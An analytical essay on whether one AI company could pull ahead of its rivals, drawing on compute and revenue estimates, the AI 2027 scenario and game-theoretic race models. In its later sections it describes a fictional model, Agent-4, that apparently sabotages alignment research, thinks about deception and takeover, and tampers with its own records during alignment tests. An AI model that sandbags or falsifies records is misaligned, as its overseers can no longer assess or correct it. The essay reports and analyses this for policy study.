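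Companies also found ways to sell dangerous models while withholding some of their capabilities. With Fable 5, Anthropic sold the public most of what its new model could do, but not the hacking. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a similar plan by OpenAI to release Astra broadly but at first limit advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers. Such arrangements let the public use new models sooner.

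Anthropic says it withheld Mythos Preview, the model with the longest delay, mainly because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Its safety policy did not require the delay, which makes such decisions harder to predict than if they followed a rule. Another company, or Anthropic in a tighter race, could decide differently. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which had comparable hacking skills, 16 days after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview.

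Rankings of released models are biased against the leader. The first company to build a dangerous model has to work out safeguards before releasing it, while its rivals can go on releasing weaker models. The leader's advantage therefore looks smaller than it is, or the company appears to have lost the lead. Anthropic was in this position in March and April 2026.

Safety and security problems can also slow a company's own use of its models, which makes a hidden lead less valuable. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal use of the model behind the Erdős result because of safety and alignment failures. It had restored limited access by 22 July, two months after announcing the result. In August, OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules. In AI 2027, OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 from the public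 but faces no similar interruption to its internal use, and thousands of copies work on the model's successor.

Cost and scarce computing power are weaker explanations for the delays so far. Newman thinks "the brief era of universal access to cutting-edge AI is ending", because agents use so much computing power. A company short of chips has to choose between selling a model and using it for research, and in AI 2027 OpenBrain chooses research. But OpenAI said each of Astra's ten results cost about $2,000 to find, which many companies and laboratories could afford. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the Navier–Stokes effort cost millions, but most of that was for running thousands of agents, which few customers would want to do. Scarcity would matter more if AI became good enough at research that a company could earn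 more by using a model in-house than by selling it.

### What disclosure would reveal

To judge the size of a lead, outsiders need to know when each company's staff first had a model and how capable it was then. Anthropic disclosed the date for Mythos Preview, but 42 days afterward. OpenAI has described some of what Astra and the mathematics model could do before release, but the earliest known dates for both come from particular projects. The Erdős result and the olympiad medal likewise show only that a model existed by a certain day, and it may have existed for weeks before.

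Company reports could fill some of this gap. Anthropic promises in its scaling policy to report regularly on the risks of its models, and these reports must cover an internal model if the company decides it is significantly riskier than its public ones. But when Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally, the report in force discussed nothing more capable than Opus 4.6, a weaker model.

California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. The law exempts these summaries from public-records requests, so officials might learn of a hidden model without the public finding out. The summaries also cover a model's dangers rather than its lead over rivals. And they could come too late to reveal a model before its announcement,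 since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview after only six weeks of internal use.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain has promised to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but the agreement covers only external deployment. So in May 2027, when OpenBrain has been using Agent-3 internally for about two months, the British still haven't been told about it. They get useful information and limited access to some copies of Agent-3 only in August, when the White House wants the goodwill of its closest intelligence allies.

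Outside evaluators could find out more by working on the companies' premises, which Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to allow. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that a model like Astra now has to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it. Anthropic ran a similar check on Mythos Preview. An evaluator with access to the records of these checks could find the exact day internal use began and compare how long each company waits before release.

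Dates alone would still not show which company's model was better. For that, the same evaluators would have to run the same tests on both companies' internal models at about the same time, and the tests would have to be hard enough to tell the models apart. METR had access to Mythos Preview weeks before its announcement, but METR's tasks were too easy to measure the model's time horizon reliably.

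## Whether computing power and automated research will pull one company ahead

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's unreleased models matter mainly because they do research. According to the argument that AI will pull one company ahead, a company with a better model than its rivals can use it to speed up its own research and build the next model sooner. That model is even better at research, so the cycle repeats faster. The first company to start this cycle should therefore see even a small lead grow.

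Each step is plausible, but the conclusion depends on what "lead" means. Suppose that Alder and Birch, the two invented companies, follow the same path, with Birch two months behind. On 1 January Alder gets a model that makes its overall progress five times faster. Birch gets an equally good model on 1 March and speeds up by the same amount. The table gives each company's level in months of ordinary progress, counting from the point where research speeds up.

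| Date | Alder's level | Birch's level | Gap in ordinary progress | Catch-up lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November | −2 | −4 | 2 months | 2 months |
| 1 January | 0 | −2 | 2 months | 2 months |
| 1 February | 5 | −1 | 6 months | 2 months |
| 1 March | 10 | 0 | 10 months | 2 months |
| 1 May | 20 | 10 | 10 months | 2 months |

In January and February Alder improves five times as fast as Birch, and anyone comparing their models would see Alder pulling away. By March the score gap equals ten months of progress at Birch's pace, but the catch-up lag is still two months, because Birch reaches every level exactly two months after Alder.

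The lag grows only if the follower is slower than the leader was at the same stage. Being slower than the leader is today isn't enough. If Birch's new model made its progress four times faster instead of five, Birch would reach level 10 two and a half months after Alder, and level 20 three months after. In general:

monthly change in the lag = 1 − (follower's speed now ÷ leader's speed when it was at the follower's present level)

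With speeds of four and five, Birch loses a fifth of a month every month.

The capability gap can also close quickly. If Alder ran out of improvements at level 20, Birch would catch up two months later, however large the gap had looked. In AI 2027, OpenBrain nearly runs out of improvements in September 2027, when it is making a year's algorithmic progress every week and is about to reach the limits of Agent-4's design. It keeps its lead because Agent-4 finds a new design, Agent-5.

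### DeepCent's extra month

In August 2027, DeepCent's research multiplier is less than half of OpenBrain's, but it matches OpenBrain's from two months earlier. If DeepCent's multiplier kept rising as OpenBrain's had, DeepCent would stay two months behind.

By November, DeepCent is three months behind OpenBrain, having taken three months to make progress that took OpenBrain two. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute DeepCent's slower pace mainly to its having 10% of the world's AI computing power, compared with OpenBrain's 20%. They expect new restrictions on chip exports to make the gap more likely to grow.

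One extra month is a small gain for an intelligence explosion, but OpenBrain's main advantage by then is how much research it can do in a month. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a technical supplement to the scenario, gives the leading company an average research multiplier of 10 in the second quarter of 2027, 50 in the third and 2,000 in the fourth if it races. At the fourth-quarter average, one month would equal 167 years of unaided algorithmic progress, assuming there were that much left to discover. In the scenario, defence officials worry in August that a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent defenceless against cyberattack. With these multipliers, a much shorter lead might have the same effect.

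The supplement also makes the American rivals' position harder to understand. For illustration, Dean assumes that OpenAI leads in 2027 and projects how much of the world's AI computing power each group will be using at the end of that year: OpenAI 20%, Google's AGI work 16%, xAI 12%, China's AGI work 12% and Anthropic 11%. Google would have four fifths as much computing power as the leader, and more than DeepCent. Yet in the story, the American rivals are about three times as far behind the leader as DeepCent is.

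DeepCent is closer to the leader because it stole Agent-2 and had a spy passing on the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4. In AI 2027, then, access to the leader's work helps a company more than hardware does, since computing power alone can't explain why an American company with 16% of the world's supply trails by half a year.

### Computing power by company

Dean expected each of the two or three largest developers to have 15–20% of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2027, up from 5–10% in early 2025. He measured computing power in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a standard AI chip of 2023–24) that would do the same work.

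Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how much hardware, owned or rented, five developers were using. The last column below shows each estimate as a share of the world's working supply at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts at 16 million H100 equivalents.

| Developer | End of 2024, millions of H100 equivalents | End of 2025 | 90% range for end of 2025 | Share of world supply, end of 2025 |
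|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 | 4% |

*AI 2027* was about right on the size of the biggest developer. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave the fictional OpenBrain 2.5 million H100 equivalents and two gigawatts of power in late 2025, and OpenAI ended that year with about 1.7 million and 1.9 gigawatts. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes OpenAI's hardware lead over Google DeepMind as narrow at best, since the ranges for the two companies overlap almost entirely.

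The estimates differ a lot in quality. The estimate for OpenAI is the most reliable, because the company disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres and Epoch AI got nearly the same answer from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing. The estimate for Anthropic depends on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI is not an ideal source because it competes with Anthropic, and the spending figures suggest a wider gap between the two companies. Anthropic reportedly paid $6.8 billion for cloud computing in 2025, 42% of OpenAI's $16.3 billion. Both sets of figures may be right, because Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year and many of its chips are cheaper Amazon and Google designs.

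The estimate for Google DeepMind is the least certain. Epoch AI estimated that Google as a whole had about 3.4 million H100 equivalents in operation, and that DeepMind's share was probably between a third and two thirds. Google could therefore give DeepMind about twice OpenAI's computing power by reassigning hardware it already has, but it would have to take the chips from its advertising systems and its cloud customers, including Anthropic. About half of Google's AI hardware went to the cloud business in 2025, and the company expected slightly more than half to go there in 2026.

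During 2026 Anthropic narrowed the gap with OpenAI. In May it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, for $1.25 billion a month. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, and estimates that this spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter spending was equivalent to about $40 billion a year, four fifths of that amount.

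The comparison slightly overstates Anthropic's position. OpenAI's spending was also rising, so its third-quarter rate may have been above $50 billion, and Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic paid a large premium for Colossus. Still, if Anthropic was at four fifths of OpenAI's level and both growth rates held, it would pass OpenAI about nine months later, in mid-2027. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain's advantage is becoming unassailable at that point.

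Hardware is becoming concentrated in two companies rather than one. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working supply at the end of 2025. In its illustration, their combined hardware keeps growing a third faster than the total, so a 20% share would become 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. At the same rate, a share of 15–20% at the end of 2025 would become 27–36% by the end of 2027. Split evenly, that is 13–18% each, close to Dean's forecast for the largest developers. His forecast of concentration could therefore be right even if no single company pulls ahead as OpenBrain does in AI 2027.

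The concentration can't continue for long at that rate. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, which is slower than OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing. Once the leaders use most of the world's chips, their hardware can grow only as fast as the total, and either company could outgrow the other only by taking a larger share of the supply.

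### Whether more hardware has meant faster progress

Computing power did not determine which company advanced fastest. Google DeepMind had about 90% of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 but fell well behind on Epoch's index in 2026. Anthropic had at most two thirds of OpenAI's computing power, yet it caught up and took first place in June.

SpaceXAI is an even clearer case of a company with plenty of computing power but no leading model. After renting hardware to Anthropic, SpaceX still had about 1.1 million H100 equivalents available for its own AI work in mid-2026, according to Epoch AI. That was nearly twice what xAI had used six months earlier, when its models had already dropped out of the leading group.

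These totals include the hardware that serves customers, which doesn't directly help develop the next model. Epoch AI estimates that half of OpenAI's computing power went to research and development in 2025, or around 900,000 H100 equivalents at the end of the year. Anthropic spent more than half of its budget on research and development. If its share was 60%, it had about 700,000 H100 equivalents for research. Epoch roughly estimates that DeepMind had around a million, based on a line in the accounts of Google's parent company that mostly covers AI research. These estimates are so uncertain that the three companies could have been in any order. They were certainly closer to one another in research hardware than OpenBrain and DeepCent are.

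A company can also change how much of its computing power it gives to research. Dean expected the leader to cut the share serving customers from 33% in 2024 to 13% in late 2027, and to raise the share for research experiments from 4% to 35%. He called this part of his work a best guess rather than an informed forecast. So far, OpenAI's share for research and development has instead fallen, from more than half in 2024 to about half in 2025, according to Epoch AI, as the company served around a billion users.

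If OpenAI cut the share of its hardware that serves customers to 13%, it would have about 1.7 times as much for everything else. That gain would be larger than its entire hardware lead over Anthropic at the end of 2025. But revenue from customers helps pay for next year's chips, and a rival could make the same switch. In AI 2027, OpenBrain can do this because no rival is close enough to win over its customers with a comparable model.

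Hardware may also matter more later than the record of 2025 and 2026 suggests. As long as good researchers are scarce, a company with better people can beat one with more chips. Once a company can run hundreds of thousands of AI researchers, it has plenty of labour, and computing power limits how many of their ideas it can test. Dean keeps the share of hardware that runs AI researchers at only 6% throughout 2027 because a larger share would add workers but leave less hardware for their experiments.

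In that world, a company with less computing power would have a lower research multiplier even with equally good models. In AI 2027, DeepCent has half of OpenBrain's hardware and moves at two thirds of its speed at the same stage. Interpolating from that one case, a company with two thirds of the leader's hardware, like Anthropic at the end of 2025, would move at roughly four fifths of the leader's speed and fall about two and a half months further behind each year. With four fifths of the hardware, it would fall about a month and a half further behind each year.

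This estimate relies too heavily on a single point in a fictional story, but it gives a sense of scale. Hardware differences like those between OpenAI and Anthropic could widen a two-month lag to four months over a year, but they could not put one company far ahead within weeks.

### Revenue

A company's lead can also grow without AI doing any research. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more computing power, which produces better AI.

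Dean projected that OpenBrain would take in $45 billion in revenue in 2026 and reach an annual rate of $50 billion by the end of the year. Two real companies were in that range by the summer. You and Bye put OpenAI's annual revenue rate at over $40 billion in August, up from $13 billion a year earlier. They report that Anthropic's had reached $65 billion by the end of July, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025.

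Anthropic's lead on these figures is partly due to accounting. When customers buy its models through a cloud company such as Amazon, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only the share it receives. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI estimated early in 2026 that its own method would have reduced Anthropic's annual revenue rate from $30 billion to $22 billion. The same proportional reduction would bring $65 billion down to about $48 billion. Anthropic would still lead, by perhaps 20% instead of 60%, though the estimate comes from a rival and the mix of sales may have changed since.

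In Anthropic's case, the loop turned a good product into additional hardware in about six months. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, around the time when, according to You and Bye, coding agents may have become good enough for demand to take off. Its annual revenue rate more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. In April it signed large contracts with Amazon and Google for future capacity, and in May it rented Colossus 1, which was already built.

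The new hardware can't explain why Anthropic took the lead in June, because its staff had been using Mythos Preview since February, before the Colossus deal. If the extra computing power produced a better model, the effect would show later, perhaps in Fable 5.2 in November. A delay of six months or more is long compared with leads that have usually lasted weeks, so a company has to stay ahead through several releases before its sales can widen its lead much.

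Investors also weaken the loop, because they can pay for hardware before the revenue arrives. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's case to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further growth. A company that falls behind for a few months can keep building as long as investors expect it to recover. The market has also been growing so fast that OpenAI tripled its revenue in a year despite Anthropic's gains.

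Money looks like a good reason to expect two companies to pull ahead of the rest, as Newman does, but a weaker reason to expect one of them to pull ahead of the other. You and Bye point out that every other independent model developer had annualized revenue below $1 billion in late 2025 or 2026.

### What followers get from the leader

A company behind the leader doesn't have to repeat everything the leader did. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than the final training of models, and found the same pattern at other developers. Many experiments fail, so a company that learns which ones worked can skip much of this computing and keep up with less hardware.

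The Chinese developers are probably the best evidence of this. Epoch AI reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, yet they have stayed roughly six or seven months behind. The formula for the lag implies that they moved about as fast as the American leaders did at the same stage. The estimates are too rough to rule out a change of a month or two in the lag, but firms with so much less money would have fallen steadily further behind if each had to discover everything for itself.

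Followers benefit partly because old capabilities get cheaper. Kokotajlo and colleagues cite an Epoch estimate that the price of using AI at a fixed level of ability falls about 50-fold a year. That estimate covers running a model, not creating one, but better chips and methods make both cheaper. A follower gets more for its money because it buys its chips later than the leader did.

People also carry knowledge between companies. In 2025, Meta recruited heavily from rivals and spent $15 billion on a deal whose main purpose was to hire the head of the data company Scale AI. Its Muse Spark model, released in April 2026, was about two months behind the leaders. The recruits don't explain all of this progress, because Meta also quadrupled the computing power of its frontier AI group during 2025. But together, the recruits' knowledge and a million H100 equivalents brought Meta close to the frontier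 in under a year.

Published research helps the leading company as well as its rivals, because a company that is ahead overall can still be behind on a particular technique. To train Agent-2, OpenBrain filters artificial training data with a method that Kokotajlo and colleagues trace to DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 3.1, two models whose developers published how they made them.

In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate another, as OpenBrain does to make Agent-3-mini from Agent-3. A rival can do something similar by buying access to a model and training its own on the answers. If the nine-month projection in Tom's Hardware is right, preventing such copying would add two or three months to China's lag.

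All these channels could narrow. A company can keep its best model in-house, which gives rivals no answers to copy. It can also publish less and watch its staff more closely. OpenBrain does all of this, but in May 2027 its employees still share houses and go to parties with people from other AI companies, and many of its secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation. The government then requires security clearances, and later wiretaps employees and catches the last Chinese spy. DeepCent's lag starts to grow only after that.

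AI 2027 is therefore consistent with Harms's view that spillover keeps companies close together, because in its scenario OpenBrain and the government shut the spillover off. Nothing as drastic had happened by late 2026. Even when Anthropic and OpenAI withheld models, rivals learned from their announcements what was possible.

### How much AI speeds up research so far

The compounding argument holds only if AI speeds up research substantially, and more at one company than at another. There is good evidence that AI companies use their models far more than they used to, but much less evidence of how much faster they progress as a result.

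Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers had recently been doubling about every month. The figure values their usage at the prices OpenAI charges customers, not at the company's own cost. The trend is too steep to last. At constant prices, an activity that used 1% of OpenAI's hardware and doubled every month would use all of it within about eight months, even if the hardware grew fourfold a year.

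More usage doesn't mean proportionally more progress, because a researcher who can start 20 agents at once will use them for work that wasn't worth doing before and will throw much of it away. The trend also doesn't show whether OpenAI is ahead in automating research, because there is no comparable data over time for Anthropic or Google.

By Anthropic's own index, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research in August 2026. In the scenario, AI systems do most of OpenBrain's research a year later. Anthropic's figure doesn't translate into a large research multiplier. If the 26% had taken up 26% of the staff's time and Claude now did it instantly, the remaining 74% would still take as long as before, so the whole would go only 1.35 times faster. The true effect could be larger if Claude also helped with the rest, or smaller if experiments rather than staff time limit the pace.

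A modest speed-up also fits Anthropic's findings on Mythos Preview and Redwood Research's estimate of a 1.6-fold speed-up in research engineering alone. In AI 2027, AI speeds up OpenBrain's overall algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.5 or more in 2026, so the real companies were probably somewhat behind the scenario.

At multipliers this low, even a clear advantage in automation adds little to a company's lead. If a leader has a multiplier of 1.5 and a follower gets only 1.25 from equally good models, their overall speeds are 1.25 and 1.125, because AI help speeds up only the algorithmic half of progress. The follower moves at 90% of the leader's speed and falls behind by just over a month each year. With multipliers of 10 and 5, the overall speeds would be 5.5 and 3, and the follower would fall behind by more than five months each year.

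Those figures depend on the follower staying worse at using AI for research, however good its models become. That could happen if the company had less hardware for experiments, or if safety problems kept its staff from using its best models, as they did at OpenAI in 2026. A follower that was only late would reach the same multiplier when its models caught up, and would lose no more time.

The lags between released models do not yet show a leader pulling away. On Epoch's index, the second company's average delay in matching the first rose and fell between early 2025 and the spring of 2026, with no steady upward trend. If automated research begins to pull one company ahead, its rivals will take longer and longer to match each new model. A record margin at launch would not be enough to show this, because two companies on the same accelerating path would also produce record margins.

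## What a close race does to the decision to slow down

OpenBrain's two-month lead over DeepCent matters most in autumn 2027, when OpenBrain's safety team wants to stop using Agent-4. The model does better on some alignment tasks (work on giving AI systems the goals their makers intend) when researchers add random noise to it, as if it had been using some of its ability to sabotage them. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that copies of Agent-4 often think about deception and AI takeover when their work gives them no reason to. But the probes raise false alarms, and the rest of the evidence is circumstantial.

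The safety team proposes going back to Agent-3 and using it to design a system that is less capable but that people can understand. Other researchers and executives want to continue. As Kokotajlo and colleagues tell it, the case for continuing depends on four claims:

1. The evidence against Agent-4 is inconclusive.
2. DeepCent is two months behind, and a pause would last long enough for it to catch up.
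3. Nothing acceptable would stop DeepCent in the meantime, since the options are military strikes on its data centres and a last-minute treaty.
4. Letting China take the lead would be worse than continuing with Agent-4.

In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain spends October 2027 training Safer-1, which speeds up algorithmic progress 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. OpenBrain doesn't get back to Agent-4's October level until January 2028, with Safer-2. Rebuilding its models therefore takes about three months, one month longer than its lead. With a nine-month lead, the top of AI 2027's range for 2025, OpenBrain could have rebuilt them and still been about six months ahead.

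Whether a Chinese lead would be worse than Agent-4 depends on how bad each outcome is. Suppose the committee values a safe American AI at 1, a safe Chinese AI at 0.3 and a disaster at 0, and a pause is certain to give DeepCent the lead. If Agent-4 has a 50% chance of causing a disaster, continuing is worth 0.5. Pausing is worth 0.3 if DeepCent's model is safe and 0.15 if it is as dangerous as Agent-4. On these numbers, the committee should continue despite the 50% risk of disaster.

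DeepCent's model is probably dangerous, partly because of the race. In the slowdown ending, DeepCent suspects that its model has the same fault as Agent-4, but it can't slow down without falling further behind. So it looks for an alignment method that barely slows it down, and picks one that seems good enough to people with little experience of the problem.

### How OpenBrain gets its lead back

By December, DeepCent has caught up with OpenBrain. But OpenBrain's merger with its American rivals has raised its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. American cyberattacks, and the precautions DeepCent takes against them, slow DeepCent by 25% and later by 40%. By February, OpenBrain's research multiplier is 200 and DeepCent's is 150.

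OpenBrain recovers from a three-month detour by merging with other American companies and using their computing power. Those companies had built up 30% of the world's AI computing power in the hope of competing with OpenBrain. OpenBrain can do this only once, because the merger leaves no other large American company to absorb.

The merger needs the rivals' consent. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the Defense Production Act would work because the rival companies' leaders don't sue and accept token payments for their hardware. Their companies are half a year behind by then, so their seats in the merged organisation are probably the most power they can hope for.

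### The same choice with three American companies

Suppose that Alder and Birch, the two invented companies, are also American, and that in October 2027 Alder is one month behind OpenBrain and Birch is two. DeepCent is still two months behind. The table shows what happens if only OpenBrain stops to rebuild. Each level of capability is labeled with the month when OpenBrain would have reached it without stopping.

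| Month | OpenBrain | Alder | Birch and DeepCent |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | October | September | August |
| November 2027 | Below October | October | September |
| December 2027 | Below October | November | October |
| January 2028 | October | December | November |

If OpenBrain stops alone, it goes from one month ahead of Alder to two months behind. Alder and Birch can't risk stopping alone either, because they are already behind. The real frontier AI companies were about this close to each other in 2025 and 2026.

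The American government, however, now loses less by pausing OpenBrain, because Alder stays a month ahead of DeepCent throughout and the pause no longer gives China the lead. Suppose that the government values a safe AI from Alder at 0.9, slightly less than one from OpenBrain. If Alder's model also has an even chance of causing a disaster, stopping OpenBrain is worth 0.45, nearly as much as the 0.5 for continuing. If Alder's risk is only 30%, stopping OpenBrain is worth 0.63, and the government should do it. A close domestic rival makes it easier for officials to stop a suspect project, although it makes it harder for the project's own managers to do so.

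*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (Steven Veld, AI Futures Project, 2026) describes a race much like this one. OpenBrain has two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each one month behind. When the memo about Agent-4 leaks, the president orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, to test each other's alignment. The results are ambiguous, partly because Agent-4 has tampered with its own records, but officials conclude that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned. The president shuts it down and lets Elara-3 continue under strict controls, a decision that would have been harder if America's next-best model had been six months older.

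The government then has to decide which company should absorb which. In AI 2027, OpenBrain is the obvious company to absorb the others. In the example with Alder, the president would be giving the best working project in the country to a company that had just shut down its own. Veld's president instead uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, because Elara-3 looks more trustworthy.

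Real companies might resist. In a long response to the scenario, Gatlen argues that Google, Meta and xAI have enough political weight to stop a government from favouring one company or combining them all. The argument is stronger in a close race, because a company that gives up its computing power may also give up first place. The Act does not guarantee cooperation either. According to ExoBrain (2026), when the Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic in February 2026 in a dispute over military use of Claude, the company's chief executive publicly refused to give way.

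The choice of company also determines whose safety standards apply. In Veld's scenario, Elaris fell behind partly because it kept its model's reasoning readable for longer than the others did. A government that backed whichever company was ahead would have punished Elaris for that. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes testing any new policy by whether it systematically disadvantages more cautious developers, and a merger based on capability alone would fail this test.

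Without a merger, the least careful company can set the pace for the others. But safety methods can also spread between companies. Elaris uses NeuroMorph's research on reading a model's internal workings to make its own, more efficient model safe.

Security is harder with three companies. If each has a 20% chance of losing its best model to spies in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses its model is 49%. When the companies are close, a thief gains almost as much from the third-best model as from the best, so the government has to protect all three equally well. In Veld's scenario, China has spies in all three American companies, and the White House adds staff to all three security teams.

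### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models mathematically how competition affects safety. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

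The winner's level of safety is also the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to every team. A team values its own success at 1 and another team's success at 1 minus its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind which team succeeds, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its safety level while the others keep theirs.

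Suppose every company knows the others' capabilities, OpenBrain has 0.9 and its nearest rival 0.6, and enmity is 1. If OpenBrain chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 0.4. The rival could beat it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2. That would give the rival almost a 20% chance of success and at least an 80% chance of disaster, but it would accept the gamble because losing to OpenBrain is worth nothing to it. OpenBrain can prevent this only by cutting its own safety to 0.3. The rival then can't overtake it even with no precautions, so OpenBrain wins, but with a 70% chance of disaster.

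The general rule in this case is:

leader's safety = gap in capability ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

With a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.3, OpenBrain's safety level would fall to 0.1. If enmity were 0.5, the original gap of 0.3 would allow a safety level of 0.6, because the rival would have less reason to take risks. OpenBrain uses its lead for safety in this model too, but its nearest rival's capability and hostility limit how much it can use.

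The rule does not include the number of teams, so adding ten teams far behind OpenBrain would not change OpenBrain's level of safety. More teams raise the risk only because, when capabilities are random, the top two teams tend to be closer together in a larger group. The average gap between them is a third of the range of possible capabilities with two teams, a quarter with three and a sixth with five.

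When teams don't know their own or anyone else's capability, the number of teams directly affects how much safety they choose. They all choose the same safety level, so each is equally likely to win. Cutting safety does harm only if the team that cuts it wins. Each team's chance of winning is one in two with two teams but one in five with five, so each has less reason to be careful when there are more teams.

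The next table gives the risk of disaster according to the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, when capability ranges from 0 to 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
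| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

These figures come from a case in which a team can make up any gap in capability by dropping all its precautions, and they are not forecasts. If capability matters more, the risk is much lower, and adding teams can even reduce it. For example, with an enmity of 0.5, capabilities ranging from 0 to 5, and each team knowing only its own capability, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. In that case only weak teams cut their safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

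Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but their reasoning also applies to rivals whose enmity differs. The pressure on the leader depends partly on how much the follower would mind the leader winning. If Alder minds an OpenBrain victory half as much as DeepCent does, then Alder at one month behind puts no more pressure on OpenBrain than DeepCent does at two. A close field of American companies need not be more dangerous than a race with China, provided the companies mind one another's success less than the two countries do.

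The model leaves out most of what OpenBrain's committee argues about. Each team chooses its level of safety once, so nobody can pause, learn something and start again, and the first powerful AI ends the contest. The model fits best if people think the next company to take the lead will keep it for good. If companies instead keep overtaking one another, as they did in 2025 and 2026, losing first place matters less, and they have less reason to take risks for it.

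Later work supports the link between closeness and risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that when competitors are only moderately hostile, or the trailing one is not very capable, the trailing competitor doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. Some evidence also suggests that the number of competitors has a separate effect. In a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a fragmented industry shifts more of a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

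People behave similarly in the laboratory. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a game in which two players race through a set number of rounds and decide in each whether to take precautions. Skipping them is cheaper and faster but makes a disaster more likely. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played a simplified race with a similar choice. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices.

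The result may not carry over to company boards, which have much more to lose than volunteers in an experiment. If it does, the number of companies is a concern as well as the closeness of the race, because a race with five companies has three more followers than a race with two. If the order keeps changing, every company will also be behind at some point.

### What rivals should know about one another

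In the table, the risk is lowest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that learns it is barely ahead or barely behind gains a reason to cut its safety. If this is right, public rankings and disclosures about unreleased models could make a close race more dangerous.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reached a more mixed conclusion. States that learn about their rivals' capabilities may compete less if they discover that they are far apart, or harder if they discover that they are close. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic would mostly have discovered that they were close. The paper also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely, as AI 2027 expects it to once AI does the research.

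Information looks more useful if companies can make their restraint depend on a rival's. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. Firms may race for ever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes firms that would stop if and only if their rivals stopped. When they can't observe each other properly, they end up in a war of attrition, in which each keeps going, hoping the other will give up first.

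The two sets of results are compatible. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once and cannot reward a rival's caution, so they can use information only to decide how much safety to give up. Firms that can watch each other over time can also use information to check that a rival has slowed down. To do that, they need to know what the rival is doing now more than how its best model scores. A company could in principle prove that it had stopped a training run without revealing how good the model was.

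### Reasons to want several leaders

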